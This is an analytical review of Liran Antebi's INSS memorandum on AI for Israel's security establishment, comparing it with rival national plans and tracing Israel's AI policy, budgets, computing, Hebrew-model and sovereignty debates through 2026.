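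Cyber is a more doubtful model. Israel has a national cyber authority and is a world leader in cyber, and Antebi wants a comparable programme for AI. But a small country can do very well in cyber with a few thousand very good people, whereas AI also requires computing power and data, which Israel lacked. A national body could coordinate Israel's experts, but it would need a large budget to add much computing power.

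### From secret data to a state-funded infrastructure

Antebi singles out national infrastructure and human resources as the burning issues, though the Hebrew version says only that they are among them. AI needs a great deal of computing power, which civilian companies can rent from a commercial cloud. Security bodies mostly cannot do this because of classification and other security constraints, and they have too few servers of their own. She concludes that the state should create a national solution and fund it continuously, since servers soon become outdated.

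The memorandum's argument is weakest where it moves from "commercial clouds are unsuitable" to "the state must provide the infrastructure", because a commercial company can also build a separate cloud for classified work. Since 2014, the CIA has used one that Amazon built for American intelligence agencies. In the Hebrew version, Antebi writes that security needs *mostly* rule out commercial infrastructure, which leaves room for this option, but in the English version she writes that the security community "is not allowed" to use it. Neither version compares the cost and risk of the two options. A company's cloud might be cheaper and quicker to set up, but Israel would depend on a supplier, probably a foreign one, that could raise its prices or withdraw.

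More servers would not solve the data problem either. Agencies that refuse to share results are unlikely to pool their data just because they have shared servers. The infrastructure would therefore be much less useful without the national data strategy and the sharing arrangements, which Antebi lists under other fields and does not mark as urgent.

Antebi's remedy for the staff shortage is more complete. Common job definitions and transfers between organisations would let data scientists build a career without leaving state service, and would cost little compared with a data centre. Money for recruiting and keeping people would help stop industry from drawing them away, although she does not estimate how much would be needed. Giant companies have larger budgets than some countries, so the security establishment could hardly match their pay for all its staff. It might do better to concentrate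 the money on the few specialists it cannot replace.

### A framework without prices or dates

The chapter gives no budget figures or deadlines and names no ministry to carry out the recommendations. Antebi notes only that some recommendations need large budgets while others mainly need organisational attention, and she warns that delay will harm Israel's security.

This choice is partly justified, because the chapter is a framework for a policy that did not yet exist, and precise figures from a think tank would have been guesses, especially for classified programmes. Antebi also recommends a multi-year programme, which is the normal place to set budgets and dates.

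Although the memorandum is a framework, it could still rank its recommendations, and Antebi hardly does so beyond the two urgent issues. A finance ministry could agree with all 41 recommendations without funding any. In at least five, Antebi asks Israel only to consider or examine something, and others are so broad that almost any activity would satisfy them. For example, Israel could claim to have strengthened joint research with other countries after signing a single agreement. The recommendations to create a national AI body, adopt a multi-year programme and write an ethical code are much easier to check.

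The memorandum's most serious omission is probably that it does not name a responsible ministry. Antebi expects a national AI authority, whose creation was still under discussion, to make some of the hardest choices, such as which fields Israel is too small to pursue alone. She does not say who should make these choices until the authority exists, or who should make them if the government never sets it up.

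## Rival plans, reception and what Israel has done since

While INSS was preparing the memorandum, two other groups were writing plans for the government. All three wanted the state to do more about AI, and several of their proposals overlap. A later policy that resembles one of Antebi's recommendations may therefore not have been based on it.

### The National Initiative and the Telem committee

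In 2018 Prime Minister Netanyahu asked Isaac Ben-Israel, a professor and retired major general, and Eviatar Matania, who had together planned Israel's cyber programme, to help put Israel among the five leading countries in core technologies such as AI. According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the country's preparedness, hundreds of experts volunteered and worked for about two years, with 14 professional teams. Their plan, the National Initiative, asked for NIS 10 billion (roughly $3 billion) over 2021–2025 and a national administration to run the programme. It treated AI as vital to science, the economy, health and security, and this breadth is a good reason to put one office in charge, since the plan cuts across most ministries.

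The Telem committee had a narrower task. Telem is a voluntary forum in which five public bodies share the cost of large research infrastructure: the finance and innovation ministries, the Innovation Authority, the body that funds universities, and the defence ministry's research directorate (DDR&D). Telem Forum's *Bery Report* (2023), an English version of the committee's findings, dates the committee's appointment to 16 February 2020. The committee's chair, Orna Berry, was a former chief scientist and a former executive at Google Israel. The forum asked whether the government needed to intervene to speed up AI, and told the committee to look at staff, computing, access to data, and the transfer of knowledge from universities to industry.

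Companies have reasons to invest too little in these fields, because the researchers they train may leave for competitors and the data they open up helps their rivals. In December 2020 the committee recommended spending about NIS 5 billion.

The plans differ most on who should be in charge. Antebi and the National Initiative wanted a central body. Under Telem's plan, the forum's members keep their own budgets and staff and agree on what each will do. This arrangement can start quickly because nobody has to create an authority or take powers from a ministry. Telem's plan was also the only one of the three that the government funded. But the forum has no budgetary authority, as the Comptroller points out, so it can do little to make a slow member catch up.

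They also differ on whom AI policy is mainly for. Antebi wrote about the security establishment, and the Telem committee mostly about research and industry. The National Initiative tried to cover both by treating technological strength as part of national security. The choice matters much more for computing than for staff. Israelis already move between the army and industry, but the army can't put secret data on a supercomputer it shares with students and start-ups.

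Antebi argued that Israel should not leave such an important field to "market forces only". The Telem committee first asked whether the state should intervene at all, but then recommended spending billions. Israeli companies were raising a lot of money without a national plan, so there was a reasonable case for spending less. That case was weakest for the army's classified computing, which private investors had no reason to fund.

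### Who took up the memorandum

Documents from the later policy debate show little direct sign of Antebi's study. The published abstract of the Comptroller's audit covers the government's AI plans since 2018 in detail but does not mention the study. This is only weak evidence that officials ignored it, because the Comptroller was checking what the government had done with plans that public bodies had commissioned.

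A chapter in a 2024 Springer book on military AI does cite the memorandum, but Antebi co-wrote it with the research assistant who managed her expert committee, so she is citing herself (Dolinko and Antebi (2024), in *Embracing the Organized Mess*). The pair had already published a study under the same title for a German university's observatory on military AI (Dolinko and Antebi (2023), in *Embracing the Organized Mess*), so the two works should not count as separate responses. In the chapter they still complain that Israel has no proper national strategy, budget or central management for AI, which suggests that Antebi did not think the government had adopted her main recommendations.

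*Military Artificial Intelligence and Israel's National Security* (2022), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, covers much the same subject as Antebi's memorandum. Its summary describes Israel as striving to be among the top five countries, which was the National Initiative's goal.

In January 2025, a Knesset subcommittee on AI discussed Israel's decline in the field. According to the minutes, the Knesset's *Protocol No. 9* (2025), the INSS researcher Ariel Sobelman told members that existing programmes did not amount to a national strategy. He asked the government for a vision, a strategy with one body responsible for it, and a minimum of computing power inside Israel. His requests were close to Antebi's recommendations, but he was presenting part of a newer INSS technology plan, which he had first shown the subcommittee about a year earlier. Antebi is not on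 the attendance list, but Uri Eliabayev, a member of her expert committee, opened the hearing with a briefing on new American limits on chip exports.

The memorandum may well have had some influence through Antebi's advisers, such as Eliabayev and Eran Dahan, who headed AI at DDR&D, which belongs to Telem. But Antebi could just as easily have taken ideas from others in this small circle, so it's hard to say who influenced whom. Her adviser Gil Baram directed research at Tel Aviv University's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, which Ben-Israel headed, and the National Initiative's final draft reached the National Security Council in December 2019, nine months before the memorandum came out.

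### A strategy and a national AI body

The Comptroller found that no authorised government forum ever discussed the National Initiative's recommendations, although the head of the National Security Council should have made sure that one did. Israel held five elections between April 2019 and November 2022 and went three years without a new state budget, which explains part of the delay.

The government was more receptive to the Telem committee. In August 2021 it adopted some of the committee's recommendations and allocated NIS 550 million to a first phase. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* lists a national supercomputing centre and Hebrew and Arabic language processing among the aims. *Government Resolution No. 212* (2023) also required a team led by the innovation ministry to write a national plan covering ethics, international cooperation and the use of AI in public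 services. The resolution repeatedly limits this work to the civilian sector.

The innovation minister, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, launched the plan in July 2022. Her ministry published it in January 2023, just after a new government took office, and then stopped promoting it. By the time of the audit, no body had overall responsibility for AI. Farkash-Hacohen later chaired the Knesset hearing and accused the government of failing to see the problem. She had a stake in saying so, but the Comptroller had reached much the same conclusion two months earlier.

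The Comptroller also cites Israel's fall in international rankings, from 5th to 9th in the Tortoise index between 2019 and 2024, and from 20th to 30th in Oxford's index of government readiness between 2020 and 2023. These rankings are not fully independent of the Comptroller's criticism, because both indices score governments on their AI strategy, and a country loses points for lacking one, which is what the Comptroller criticized. Tortoise ranked Israel 32nd for strategy but rated its talent and research highly.

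Israel created a central AI body, the National AI Directorate, in September 2025, five years after the memorandum's Hebrew edition. Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025) reports that it sits in the Prime Minister's Office and has a budget of NIS 120 million for 2025–2026. In October the office appointed Erez Askal to head it. According to CTech's *Netanyahu’s office takes direct control of Israel’s AI policy*, Askal, a reserve brigadier general who had commanded the visual intelligence unit, Unit 9900, got the job without a tender.

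The government had promised to approve a multi-year plan within 120 days (Port2Port, *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government*). It approved a preliminary work plan in May 2026 (JNS, *Israel launches new AI strategy*, 2026) and the national plan on 16 June, almost five months late. Netanyahu promised to make Israel an AI superpower "just as we did with cyber" (Israel National News). Antebi had used the same comparison, but anyone in Israeli technology policy could have made it, and the people who wrote the National Initiative had planned the cyber programme themselves.

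The newspaper Globes was unimpressed when Askal presented the details in August. Its article *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* counts the plan as the fourth in seven years and describes a collection of small projects, such as 30 hours of AI lessons a year for eighth and ninth graders, without an itemised budget. It is still unclear who is in charge, even with a central body. The Directorate, which has a staff of 20, published a tender for a quantum computer although the Innovation Authority already had a quantum programme and its own call for proposals, and people in the field told Globes that the two were not coordinating.

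The Directorate also differs somewhat from the national AI body Antebi wanted. Its new institute will work on problems such as fourth-grade maths and traffic on Highway 6, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). The defence ministry has built a separate organisation. Its director general, Eyal Zamir, announced in 2023 that DDR&D would get a body for AI and robotics, and the ministry opened an AI and Autonomy Administration there in January 2025. The IDF had announced a data and AI strategy by 2022, according to RSIS. The security establishment is thus better organised for AI than it was in 2020, but through its own channels, whereas Antebi wanted one authority for the whole state.

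There is also a political risk. The innovation ministry dropped its plan after the last change of government, and the Directorate is closely tied to Netanyahu, who will leave office if Eisenkot forms the next government.

### Money that nobody spent

Antebi wanted a multi-year programme with a continuing budget. Israel has nominally had one since 2021, because the government added a second phase of up to NIS 500 million in February 2023. The two phases together come to about a fifth of what the Telem committee recommended and a tenth of what the National Initiative called for.

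Much of the first phase's budget went unspent. The Comptroller's figures show how much the participating bodies had committed by the end of 2023, when the phase was due to finish.

| Part of the programme | Approved (NIS million) | Committed (NIS million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Staff and researchers | 62 | 34 | 55% |
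| Whole first phase | 550 | 220 | 40% |

Even these figures overstate the spending, since they include tens of millions committed in signed agreements but not yet spent. The second phase also started badly. Telem's members did not sign the agreement to carry it out until September 2024, a year and a half after the government approved the money.

Staff and computing, the two fields that Antebi called urgent, did worst. The body that funds universities awarded about 50 scholarships over three years, although the Telem committee had recommended roughly 1,000, and did not use the NIS 24 million set aside for hiring faculty. More money alone would not have fixed this. The agency responsible for buying computers could not spend NIS 270 million on them in two and a half years. It would probably have struggled with the billions that the National Initiative wanted, at least without many more people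 to write tenders and manage contracts.

The Israel Innovation Authority gave a much more favourable account in April 2025, crediting the programme with "impressive achievements in all its defined areas". The Authority helps run the programme and was defending its own work. Still, most of the Comptroller's figures stop at the end of 2023, and some projects arrived later.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* gives the new Directorate's budget as NIS 120 million, mostly for 2026, while Globes gives NIS 3 billion for the same year. The smaller sum is probably for setting up the office and the larger one for its programmes. Netanyahu had asked Jacob Nagel for a strategic plan, and Nagel's committee proposed NIS 25 billion over five years. Globes reports that the finance ministry has already cut a budget increase the Directorate was expecting.

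### Computing power

The Comptroller blames part of the failure in computing on DDR&D, which promised its partners infrastructure for training large models but did not build it. This is some evidence against the view that the security establishment would run a national programme better than civilians.

Israel eventually got a national supercomputer through the Innovation Authority, for NIS 160 million. Globes gives its size as about 1,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors in one passage and 4,000 leased processors in others, and considers it too small for industry and universities either way. Nagel wanted 60,000 processors. i24NEWS reports that in November 2026 Askal named a target of 100,000, along with 2 gigawatts of electricity. At $135,000 each, the price Globes quotes for Nvidia's newest model, 100,000 processors would cost $13.5 billion, more than Nagel's entire plan.

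Officials seem to know this. According to Globes, they would settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more processors for the government and universities and encourage private companies to buy tens of thousands for industry. But in the summer the electricity regulator stopped approving new data-centre connections for four months, and some companies dropped plans to come to Israel.

None of this directly addresses Antebi's concern, which was computing for bodies that cannot use a commercial cloud. A supercomputer for researchers would not handle classified work. The government's other large project, Nimbus, moves most government computing to a cloud that Amazon and Google provide, and the IDF takes part. Israel has therefore gone some way towards the option that Antebi hardly considered, in which private companies build a cloud to the state's requirements. It is not publicly known how much secret material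 the army is prepared to put there.

### Hebrew language processing

Of the memorandum's recommendations, the one on Hebrew came closest to having its approved budget spent. The state committed 76 percent of the money, but the figure would have been 56 percent without the main contract, which DDR&D signed on 31 December 2023, the last day of the first phase. The NIS 37 million contract, for a Hebrew and Arabic language model, went to an international company, with a first model due in mid-2025.

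Globes reports instead that the state shelved the Hebrew model after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. That account must be incomplete, because DDR&D signed its contract a year later. But ChatGPT did change the reason for having such a model. Antebi wanted Hebrew language processing because the army works in Hebrew and the tools were poor. Now that foreign models handle Hebrew, the Directorate talks about an Israeli model, not necessarily in Hebrew, that foreign companies or governments could not withdraw.

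Israel has asked for proposals for a state-funded AI model but does not yet know who would build it. Some Israeli start-ups that developed their own models have closed or been sold, and Globes reports that Decart, the latest hope, is heading for a sale to Anthropic. The model would also have to be good enough for people to use, which is hard when the leading companies release a new one every few weeks.

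### Standards and ethics for the security establishment

As far as is publicly known, Israel has done least about the ethical code and safety standards that Antebi wanted for the army and the intelligence services. The civilian side has had some attention. *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020) described Israel's approach to AI and human rights for a Council of Europe committee, drawing largely on the National Initiative's report. The innovation and justice ministries later wrote principles for regulating AI, but the government had not approved them by the end of the audit.

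These principles would not have settled Antebi's questions anyway. The national programme of April 2025 explicitly excludes defence, which the Israel Innovation Authority says other bodies handle separately. The Comptroller compares Israel unfavourably with the European Union, but the EU's AI Act exempts military uses, so adopting it in full would not give Israel a rule on how long an officer must spend checking a target.

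When Dolinko and Antebi wrote their chapter, neither the IDF nor the defence ministry had published a position on the ethics of military AI. The IDF may have internal rules, and these could guide officers even if they are secret. But secret rules would do little to persuade outsiders in a dispute like the one over Lavender, because outsiders could not compare the army's conduct with them.

### Dependence on foreign infrastructure

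In 2020 Antebi's main worry about infrastructure was that the security establishment had too few servers. Since then the debate has moved towards who controls them. The Biden administration's rules, which Eliabayev explained to the Knesset, put Israel in a middle group of about 150 countries and capped its purchases at 50,000 advanced processors, or 100,000 if it signed an agreement with Washington. Eighteen close allies had no cap. Sobelman compared dependence on foreign computing to dependence on foreign water, wheat or energy. He also predicted that without domestic computing, Israeli companies would build applications on other people's models and never lead in developing their own.

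The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025, before the main restrictions took effect. Sobelman had warned in January that it would be a mistake to relax if this happened, and he had a point, because the episode showed that Israel's closest ally could limit its AI industry with one regulation. Companies can also impose limits, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. A classified programme that runs on a foreign company's cloud has to plan for this kind of risk.

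INSS's *Digital Sovereignty*, published in February 2026, describes a paradox in which Israel leads in developing advanced technology but depends more and more on foreign cloud providers and chip supply chains. The paper treats control over digital infrastructure as a strategic question of the highest importance. It proposes new infrastructure and regulation, but in a way meant to preserve the openness that Israeli innovation depends on.

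Askal took up the same theme in November 2026, warning that Israel could lose much of its sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years if it did not plan how to bring AI into services such as electricity and water, according to The Jerusalem Post. Yet in August the government was planning to build its own supercomputer abroad because that would be faster. Even a data centre in the Negev would run on Nvidia's chips, and Israel would need American permission to replace them if Washington brought back export limits. But nobody abroad could switch off the machines already installed there, which may matter most to an army at war.
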